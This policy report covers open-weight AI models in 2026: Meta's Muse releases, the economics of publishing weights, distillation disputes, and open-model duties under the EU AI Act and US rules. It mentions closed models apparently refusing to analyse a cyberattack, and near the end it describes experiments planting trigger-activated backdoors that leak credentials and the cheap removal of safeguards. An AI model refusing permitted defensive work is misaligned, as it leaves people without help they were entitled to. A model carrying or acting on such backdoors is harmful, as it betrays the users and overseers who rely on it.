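On 10 August Meta published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). It uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, calls an improvement on the old "janky" Llama licences. The same day, Meta promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2, and Zuckerberg published an essay of about 6,500 words. Citizen Digital's *Meta releases new AI model as Zuckerberg lays out vision* quotes his main argument, that people should distribute superintelligence widely "rather than centralizing" it. He also wanted American open models to be the best in the world.

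Journalists pointed to other motives. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta wanted to reassure investors and regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising", although adverts pay for most of Meta's AI.

| Date | Model | What Meta released |
|---|---|---|
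| February 2023 | LLaMA | Weights for approved researchers, which then leaked |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Weights, with a licence for most commercial use |
| April to July 2024 | Llama 3 and 3.1 | Weights |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Weights, without a technical report |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Access through Meta's apps and, for a few partners, an API |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Weights, under Apache 2.0 |
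| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | No weights |
| 12 October 2026 | Wonder and Wonder Full | No weights |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Weights, with commercial limits |

PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Muse Spark Open is the promised open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2. In August, Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) had reported that it would arrive in the "coming weeks". The release took more than nine weeks, and by then Meta had replaced Muse Spark 1.2 twice. Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3, it wouldn't say whether it would open that model too.

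Wang has since said more plainly that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. The same article notes that Zuckerberg had recently suggested it could be dangerous for rivals to keep their most powerful models secret, as Meta now does with Wonder.

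Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be public, and says the model met the company's thresholds for release. Meta published a model card with the weights but left the full evaluation report for later. The announcement doesn't mention any test of an altered version of the model, like the test OpenAI published for gpt-oss.

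The model is probably the best American one that people can download, but it isn't the best overall. *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* (The Indian Express) reports that Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 all scored higher on a test of coding agents. Lambert (2026) estimates in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that Meta's model and Beam, from the US company Reflection, roughly halved the gap between American and Chinese open models. Without those two, he says, more than 20 Chinese models would be better than the best Western one.

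### What publishing costs a company

DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* gives August API prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. A customer who sends a billion tokens a month and gets 200 million back would pay $1,250 plus $850, or $2,100.

Suppose the computing for this customer costs $900 a month (this and the remaining figures are invented), which leaves the developer $1,200 towards training and profit. If the developer publishes the weights, a hosting company can run the same model. The host has no training costs to recover, so it can charge $1,100 and still keep $200. The developer then gives up $1,000 a month if it matches that price, or $1,200 if it loses the customer.

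| Monthly income after computing costs | API company with 100,000 such customers | Trailing company with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights closed | $120 million | $1.2 million |
| Weights open, price matched | $20 million | $0.2 million |
| Cost of publishing | $100 million | $1 million |

A company that depends on its API revenue would lose five-sixths of this income and might be unable to pay for its next model. The trailing company loses the same proportion, but the loss will hardly affect it if it earns its money elsewhere. Meta's advertising brought in $59.36 billion in one quarter, according to PPC Land, or nearly $20 billion a month. A loss of $1 million is about 0.005 per cent of that monthly figure.

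The trailing company also benefits when outside developers improve its model and write software for it, because it can use their work in its own products. Cheap copies of the model push down the prices rivals can charge, which hurts the market leader most and makes the trailing company less likely to depend on the leader's model one day.

A chip seller such as Nvidia gains when customers use models more. If the customer uses the model twice as much because of the lower price, the host's computing bill rises from $900 to $1,800, and some of that goes on chips. Nvidia doesn't mind much whose model runs on them. Cloud companies have a similar interest, because they can rent out computers for models they didn't have to train.

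The same trade-off helps explain why Meta closed Muse Spark. Once Meta wanted to sell access to its models, publishing the best one would mean losing future API customers as well as revealing technical secrets. Meta loses less by publishing an older model, because customers who need the newest one still have to pay for it.

The licence for Muse Spark Open requires a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue to get a separate agreement before offering the model through an API, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. This further protects Meta by letting it charge hosts that would otherwise undercut it. DeepSeek's MIT licence has no such condition.

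Hosting a model also gives its developer data that it wouldn't get from downloaded copies. Meta charges less to customers who let it train future models on their requests and the answers. The customer in the example would pay $140 a month instead of $2,100, so Meta would give up $1,960 a month for the data.

A company with advertising revenue can push down AI prices without releasing its models' weights. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes how Meta undercut its rivals with the closed Muse Spark 1.1, while Zuckerberg complained of other labs' "very high margins". Some of the price competition that people credit to open weights may instead come from a rich company entering the market.

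Download counts are a rough measure of what Meta gained from openness. crypto.news reports 1.2 billion downloads of Llama models by early 2026, but one company can download a model many times, and the count doesn't show how many people still use it. Dunivin counted papers and found that scientists had already moved towards Chinese models.

### OpenAI's return to open weights

OpenAI earns most of its money from subscriptions and API access, so by this reasoning it should keep its models closed, and it mostly does. Before gpt-oss, its last open-weight language model was GPT-2, in 2019.

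The release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 changed developers' incentives, because customers could now get a strong reasoning model elsewhere for free. Within two weeks, Sam Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open source strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed, and that changing the strategy wasn't the highest priority. OpenAI announced its plan for an open-weight model two months later and released gpt-oss in August.

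Altman was answering a question about publishing weights, in a discussion dominated by DeepSeek, so it is reasonable to give R1 some of the credit for gpt-oss. His comment doesn't show that OpenAI would have stayed closed without R1. OpenAI also limited what it gave up, since gpt-oss was weaker than o3 on most of its tests and GPT-5, a closed model, came out two days later. Meta did much the same a year later with Wonder and Muse Spark Open.

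### The letter of July 2026

By the summer of 2026, the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Kimi K3 had just beaten leading American models on some tests, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over the alleged theft of American technology. On 22 July, more than 200 startups wrote to the government opposing a ban, according to *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* in The Indian Express.

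Two days later, 25 larger companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter that Stanford HAI answered with its case for open data. The companies make four main arguments:

- Open weights let startups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model or paying the highest prices for every task.
- They create competition between developers, and also between the companies that sell chips, hosting and software.
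- Customers keep control of their data and can change supplier.
- Defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use, and a few closed models would be single points of failure.

The companies concede that nobody can take back published weights and that altered copies are hard to trace. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

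The intrusion at Hugging Face gave new support to the third and fourth arguments. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CNBC that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was one of the closed models that had refused to analyse the attack, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

The letter's best-known supporter was Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who shared it in his first post on X. He wrote that every country would build AI and that open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity. The Indian Express also quotes him as saying that the world needs both open and closed frontier models. Nvidia would benefit from both, because it sells chips to AI developers.

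Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed on the first day. Altman said he was "glad to see this", and OpenAI signed soon afterwards. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including Google, Amazon and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Anthropic is not on Microsoft's list.

Signing the letter was easy because it doesn't commit anyone to publish a model. Fortune (2026) asked whether the closed developers' support was genuine. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said in July that having more models was "a good thing", but a few weeks later, after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, he warned about open-weight models with strong cyber skills. The two statements are compatible if he objects only to the most dangerous models, which the letter doesn't discuss separately.

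A year earlier, in a July 2025 interview, Dario Amodei had called open weights a "red herring", saying that what matters to Anthropic is whether a rival's model is better. He argued that open weights don't reveal how a model works the way source code reveals how a program works, and that somebody still has to pay to run a large model. He was right about the expense for most users, but his first claim is too strong, since outsiders have used weights to find some causes of emergent misalignment. Amodei was also talking about competition, whereas Anthropic's later warnings about GLM-5.3 concerned misuse.

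### The dispute over distillation

Anthropic's main complaint against Chinese developers is that they copy its models. On 23 February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. All three companies publish model weights, so any ability they copied could reach the public without Claude's safeguards.

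Distillation worries API companies because a model's outputs cost far less than its training. At Muse Spark 1.2's standard prices, 16 million exchanges, each with 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, would cost about $156,000. Claude costs more, but even several times that sum is tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copying helped. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to make its small distilled versions of R1, so 150,000 good ones could be useful. They couldn't replace the rest of a large model's training, though. Anthropic holds the account records, so outsiders can't check how it linked the accounts to the three companies.

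According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers had already denied a similar charge about OpenAI, telling reviewers of the *Nature* paper that R1 hadn't learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contain AI-generated text. Their denial doesn't address Anthropic's accusation, which concerns a different company's model and came five months later.

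In July the White House accused China of stealing from Anthropic, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied for help against large-scale distillation.

The July letter's signers call distillation a normal way to improve and test models, and say that narrower legal and commercial measures should deal with unlawful copying from closed models. Meta's use of distillation for Muse Glimmer is a good example of legitimate use, because Meta owned both models. Zuckerberg defended distillation in his August essay and complained that American developers face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones, according to MyJoyOnline.

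The distinction is sound, but it leaves out the hard cases. A developer may pay for an API account and break no law, yet still breach terms that forbid customers from training a competing model. Anthropic would count that as abuse, while a company that wants to catch up would benefit from a looser rule.

### Do open releases make closed developers hurry?

A free model with nearly the same abilities takes customers from a closed one, which gives the closed model's developer a reason to release its next model sooner and perhaps to test it less. The clearest evidence for earlier releases is a post by OpenAI's Sam Altman from 27 January 2025. He praised DeepSeek's open-weight model R1, called the competition invigorating and wrote that "we will pull up some releases".

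Altman didn't say which releases he meant or whether OpenAI would shorten any tests. The closed model o3-mini came out four days after his post, but its timing isn't evidence that OpenAI hurried in response to R1. Altman had said on 17 January, three days before R1's release, that o3-mini would be ready in about two weeks.

Anthropic's change to its safety policy in February 2026 is a more serious case. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if its safeguards couldn't keep up with its models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, no longer requires a pause if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Although the new policy weakened this commitment, it made Anthropic more open about risks by introducing regular risk reports.

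Competition was a documented reason for the change. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in an interview that one company's promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

However, Anthropic was talking about competitors in general. Open-weight models were several months behind the best closed ones, so OpenAI and Google were probably the more pressing concern. The policy took effect one day after Anthropic accused the three Chinese developers of distillation. The timing looks like a coincidence, since Anthropic didn't connect the two when it explained the policy.

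GovAI described policies that let a developer relax its safeguards to match a rival's weaker ones. An open-weight release could easily trigger such a policy and so lead directly to weaker safeguards at another developer. But the existence of these policies isn't evidence that a company has used them to relax its safeguards.

Companies have also slowed down despite open competitors. Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general sale, and OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, the same month Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

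Open developers may also hurry one another. Lambert points out that Reflection and Mistral had announced their new models' scores but not yet released the weights when Meta published the weights of a stronger model. He sees this as a sign of cut-throat competition. But Meta had promised the release two months earlier, so the timing doesn't prove that its rivals made it rush. The missing evaluation report is a better reason for concern, whatever caused the delay.

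### Do open weights spread power?

Zuckerberg and the signers of the July letter argue that open weights stop a few companies from controlling AI. They are partly right, because a customer can move an open-weight model from one host to another. According to Meta, seven hosting services offered Muse Spark Open at launch. A downloaded copy would also remain usable after an order like the one against Claude Fable 5.

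Running the model at home is harder. Meta advertises that it works on two Apple Mac Studio computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, but few households own even one. The licence also leaves Meta some control over the larger hosts, so the release allows more people to use the model than to sell it.

Training a model like this is still out of reach for nearly everyone. Open weights let many people adapt the models a few companies have made, but those companies still decide which models to make and when to stop publishing them. If a developer in China publishes the best open model, American users have more choice but may also come to depend on that developer. Wang sees the reverse as an opportunity. According to TechCentral.ie, he expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and thinks the centre of open AI should stay in the United States.

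Zuckerberg's safety argument is also hard to reconcile with his argument about power. In the 2024 essay, quoted by Time, he reasoned that if everyone has similar models, governments and institutions with more computing power can keep bad actors in check. That reasoning holds only if computing power remains unequal. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, replied that large actors aren't always benevolent, and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to strengthen their hold on power.

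After the 2026 essay, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Anthony Aguirre, also at the institute, asking what made Meta think that it "or anyone" could control something far more capable than people. He wants governments to pause advanced AI development. He objects to building superintelligence at all, so his objection applies equally to Wonder, OpenAI's models and Anthropic's.

Meta did offer one limit on its power. Axios reports that its independent directors are to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. The directors could stop Meta from publishing a dangerous model but would not require it to publish any, so outsiders who want a successor to Muse Spark Open still depend on Zuckerberg's view of what is good for Meta.

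## The EU AI Act: who answers for an open model

Meta can decide whether to publish a model's weights, but it still has legal duties in the European Union after it does. Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has set duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Act exempts some open models from some of these duties. Some critics think dangerous models can qualify for the exemption, while others think the remaining duties make sense only for a company that hosts its own model.

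### What the exemption covers

The Act places its duties on a model's provider, normally the developer that first makes it available in the EU. Uploading the weights to a public website counts, even if the download is free, as long as it is part of a commercial activity. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official copy of the law as amended in July 2026, lists four basic duties:

1. Keep technical documentation on how the developer trained and tested the model, and show it to the authorities on request.
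2. Give documentation to companies that build products on the model.
3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the training data.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this and from the first two duties on the list, but the last two still apply to them.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use has already provided a good deal of transparency, so there is less need for separate documentation. They add that an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal what the developer trained the model on. Mozilla's survey found that most open-weight releases don't disclose this.

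A model qualifies only if anyone may obtain, use, change and redistribute it without paying. The licence can require users to credit the developer, and it can forbid specific dangerous uses if the ban is proportionate. It can't limit the model to research or make large companies negotiate separately. Some well-known models would be disqualified by their licences alone. The developer can sell optional extras, but it can't make users buy support or hand over personal data to get the model.

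| Model | Licence | Meets the licence conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | Yes |
| Llama 2 | Separate licence for companies with over 700 million monthly users | No |
| Muse Spark Open | Separate agreement for businesses with over $20 million in revenue that offer it through an API | No |

The right-hand column applies the Commission's guidelines, which aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Unlike the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, the Act doesn't require training code for a model to count as open source. DeepSeek-R1 can therefore qualify under the Act although it would fail the Initiative's definition.

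### Where the exemption ends

The exemption doesn't apply to a model with systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause, for instance through cyberattacks or a loss of human control. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips carry out. The European Commission's *General FAQ* puts the usual lower limit for a general-purpose model at 10²³ operations, a hundredth of that.

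A common way to estimate total training compute is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. For the larger OLMo 3 model, 6 × 32 billion × 5.9 trillion is about 1.1 × 10²⁴, or a ninth of the threshold. The base model behind DeepSeek-R1 used 37 billion parameters for each of 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ in total. So R1 was probably well below the threshold too, although it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1.

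The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. A developer whose model crosses the computing-power threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk.

The provider of a model with systemic risk must meet all four basic duties and four more, whatever the model's licence. It must test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission's guidelines don't explain at length why an open licence doesn't exempt these providers from any of the duties, but the reason is fairly clear. Outsiders' ability to inspect an open model can replace some documentation but not safety work, and publishing the weights makes some safeguards easier to remove.

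### Three companies and an injured customer

Suppose a US company called Alder trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations and publishes the weights under Apache 2.0. Birch, a German company, fine-tunes them on medical text. Cedar, an online pharmacy in Spain, uses Birch's version in a chatbot, which tells a customer to take far too much of a medicine. The customer ends up in hospital. (The companies and figures are invented.)

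Alder is the model's provider. Its licence qualifies and the model is below the threshold, so Alder only has to have the copyright policy, publish the training summary and cooperate with the authorities. These duties apply even without an office in Europe, because the Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market. But the exemption means that Alder doesn't need a representative there, so the Commission may have nobody in Europe to contact. Without the exemption, Alder would have had to appoint one before publishing the model.

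Alder could avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU from its distribution. If Cedar then built the model into a product for the EU market, Cedar would count as the model's provider and take on those duties.

Birch becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computation that trained the original model. Here, that threshold is 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Birch used 3 × 10²¹, so it would have needed more than 600 times as much to exceed the threshold. Even then, it would only have had to document its own changes and data. The Commission expects few companies to exceed the threshold at present.

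If Birch doesn't know how much computation Alder used and can't estimate it, the limit for Birch's fine-tuning falls by a factor of 60, to a third of 10²³ operations. A developer that keeps its figures private can therefore make its customers more likely to become providers.

Cedar has built what the Act calls an AI system, a product with a model inside. Since 2 August 2026 it has had to tell customers they are talking to a machine. If the chatbot counts as a medical device, stricter rules for high-risk systems may also apply. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has delayed those rules for regulated products until 2 August 2028.

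| Company | Duties in this example | If Alder had used 3 × 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | Copyright policy and training summary | All the basic duties, an EU representative and the four extra duties for systemic risk |
| Birch | None as a model provider | Still none, unless its fine-tuning used more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Cedar | Tell customers that the chatbot is a machine | The same |

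The AI Act leaves compensation for the customer to other laws, such as the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The customer's simplest claim would be against Cedar, which chose the model and ran the chatbot. Cedar might recover some of the cost from Birch under their contract, but it could expect little from Alder, because the Apache licence disclaims liability to users. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts may have to decide whether this exclusion covers a company that gives away weights to promote its paid services.

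Birch and Cedar can at least report Alder if they think it has broken the rules. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* describes a channel the Commission has opened for companies to complain about the providers of models they build on.

Real products also rely on other companies' models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the US company Anysphere based the main model for its Cursor programming tool on a Moonshot AI model, and Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support.

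### Reporting incidents without seeing users

If Alder's model had been above the threshold, the overdose would probably have counted as a serious incident. The definition includes serious harm to a person's health, and the Commission counts harm that a model causes indirectly. Alder would have had to track and report such incidents. But the conversation took place on Cedar's computers, and Alder might not know that Cedar exists.

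Attacks raise the same difficulty. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026. It cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the tool ran on downloaded weights, DeepSeek could have learned of the break-ins only from others.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, partly accepts this. Özcan and colleagues explain that it acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. It encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on their models. The Code also suggests ways to find incidents without seeing users' conversations, such as reading news reports and research papers, and giving other companies a way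 to report problems. Companies that sign it promise to report a death within 10 days of learning that their model was involved, and serious harm to health within 15.

This is workable, but Alder benefits from not knowing about incidents, because the deadline never starts for one that nobody tells it about. Cedar could pass the information to Birch, and Birch to Alder, but the Act doesn't create a general duty to do so for ordinary chatbots.

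The duty to protect weights from theft is a worse fit for open models, since it makes no sense once a developer has published the weights. The Code therefore ends the duty at publication. It also exempts any model that is less capable than an open-weight model already available, so the baseline for the duty rises as more capable open-weight models are released.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while Meta had not signed. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must explain how it meets them by other means, and the Commission warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information.

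### What the Commission can do

The Commission enforces the rules on models through its AI Office. It can demand information, test a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk or recall the model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million. A recall order could stop an open developer from offering its weights, but it couldn't retrieve the copies people already have.

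These are strong powers for a small staff. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Some requests covered security, outside testing and how companies monitor their models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Open developers must publish that summary too, so these requests can reach companies that are exempt from most of the paperwork.

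According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents. The Commission wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

Uuk also describes an open letter from several policy groups and researchers, who complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and computing power. Checking computing power would matter a good deal for open models, because a developer that understated it could keep claiming an exemption it no longer qualified for.

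### California and Washington

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, and they face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

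SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. A rich company that published a large enough model would have to file the same reports with the state as a closed developer. The threshold leaves out smaller projects such as OLMo 3, and the base model behind DeepSeek-R1 would have been about 30 times too small. California also defines an incident much more narrowly than the EU does. Its definition mainly covers stolen weights, loss of control, and catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so the case of Cedar's customer wouldn't count.

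The US federal government has relied on voluntary testing. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a programme to let companies submit their leading models for review. The Straits Times reports in *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* that officials told American companies on 4 August that the programme wouldn't cover Chinese open-weight models. That was a setback for Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants compulsory reviews of both open and closed models.

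The decision matters less than it may seem because CAISI can test an open-weight model without the developer's help. It published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about six weeks after the meeting. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that CAISI had also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in May and placed it roughly eight months behind the leading models. But testing a model after its release is too late to influence that release. Chinese companies might not have submitted their models earlier to a voluntary American programme, but because they were left out, nobody will find out whether they would have.

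By late 2026 the federal debate had moved from testing models to discouraging their use. In a joint report on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a milder idea, which would require companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. It was unclear how much support this had, and the government had not restricted the models themselves.

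These proposals depend on where a model comes from, while the EU's exemption depends on its licence, capabilities and computing power. A ban based on origin would not cover an equally dangerous American model. The committees' concern about supply chains is reasonable, because companies can adapt and rename a model until its users no longer know its origin. They compare this with the Huawei telephone equipment that the United States is paying billions of dollars to replace, but equipment is easier to find than a renamed model.

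Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its Chinese models only through approved American hosts, which keep its data separate. This protects the data, but the weights could still contain something harmful.

### What the company running the model has to do

In October 2026 Microsoft and Nvidia published guidance for companies in this position. Their main warning, as reported in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, is that a company running an open-weight model may have to supply the controls that a closed model's provider would handle.

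Under the guidance, companies should establish where a file came from before testing how it behaves. A cryptographic signature lets them confirm that the file matches the one its developer published. If the file has no signature, they should record that as an open risk.

Testing alone isn't enough, because a model with a backdoor can behave normally until a particular trigger appears. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in a small Qwen model. When the trigger appeared, the model revealed a project's login details. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's parameters.

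Signatures are less useful in a chain like the one from Alder to Cedar. Birch's fine-tuning changes the file, so it no longer matches Alder's signature, and Cedar has to rely on Birch's signature instead. A valid signature also can't prove that the company that signed the model trained it honestly.

Microsoft and Nvidia therefore recommend several layers of control that a company can update quickly, including filters on questions and answers, limits on access and human oversight. Without waiting for Alder or Birch, Cedar could have blocked advice about doses or had a pharmacist check it. Either measure would probably have prevented the overdose.

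Both companies profit when businesses run open models, and telling customers to do the safety work takes them little effort. Their advice is also voluntary. But they are right that Alder can't install a filter on Cedar's computers. The weakness of this arrangement is that a small pharmacy may be much less able to find a backdoor than the companies that made the model.

### Too lenient, or made for the wrong companies?

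The argument that the exemption leaves a gap is strongest for altered models. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing power. That is far less than a third of the cost of training a leading model, so whoever removes them would normally not become a provider. The one-third rule is only a guide, and the Commission could argue that removing the safeguards significantly changes the systemic risk, but it would still have to find whoever uploaded the altered copy.

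The rules also leave a gap for older models. Developers of models released before August 2025, including R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the guidelines don't require them to retrain a model if doing so is impossible or disproportionately hard.

Others object that the Act expects too much of open developers after release. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that open-weight models will probably need different safety rules, because users can change them and developers can't recall them. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, quoted in Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, says that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an agent has permission to do. Hugging Face distributes open models, so it benefits if regulators focus on something other than the models,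 but Cedar's chatbot illustrates his point.

Both criticisms can be right, because they mostly concern different stages. Duties to test a model and reduce its risks before release suit open developers at least as well as closed ones. These duties matter more when the developer can't fix a mistake for every user later. The EU could reasonably make them stricter by requiring developers to test altered versions of their models, as OpenAI did voluntarily for gpt-oss.

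Duties to monitor use and report incidents suit the companies that run the model, because they have the records. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer is the provider even when another company's website stores the files. Hosting an open-weight model therefore doesn't by itself give a company the developer's duty to report misuse, even if the company sees thousands of customers misuse the model.
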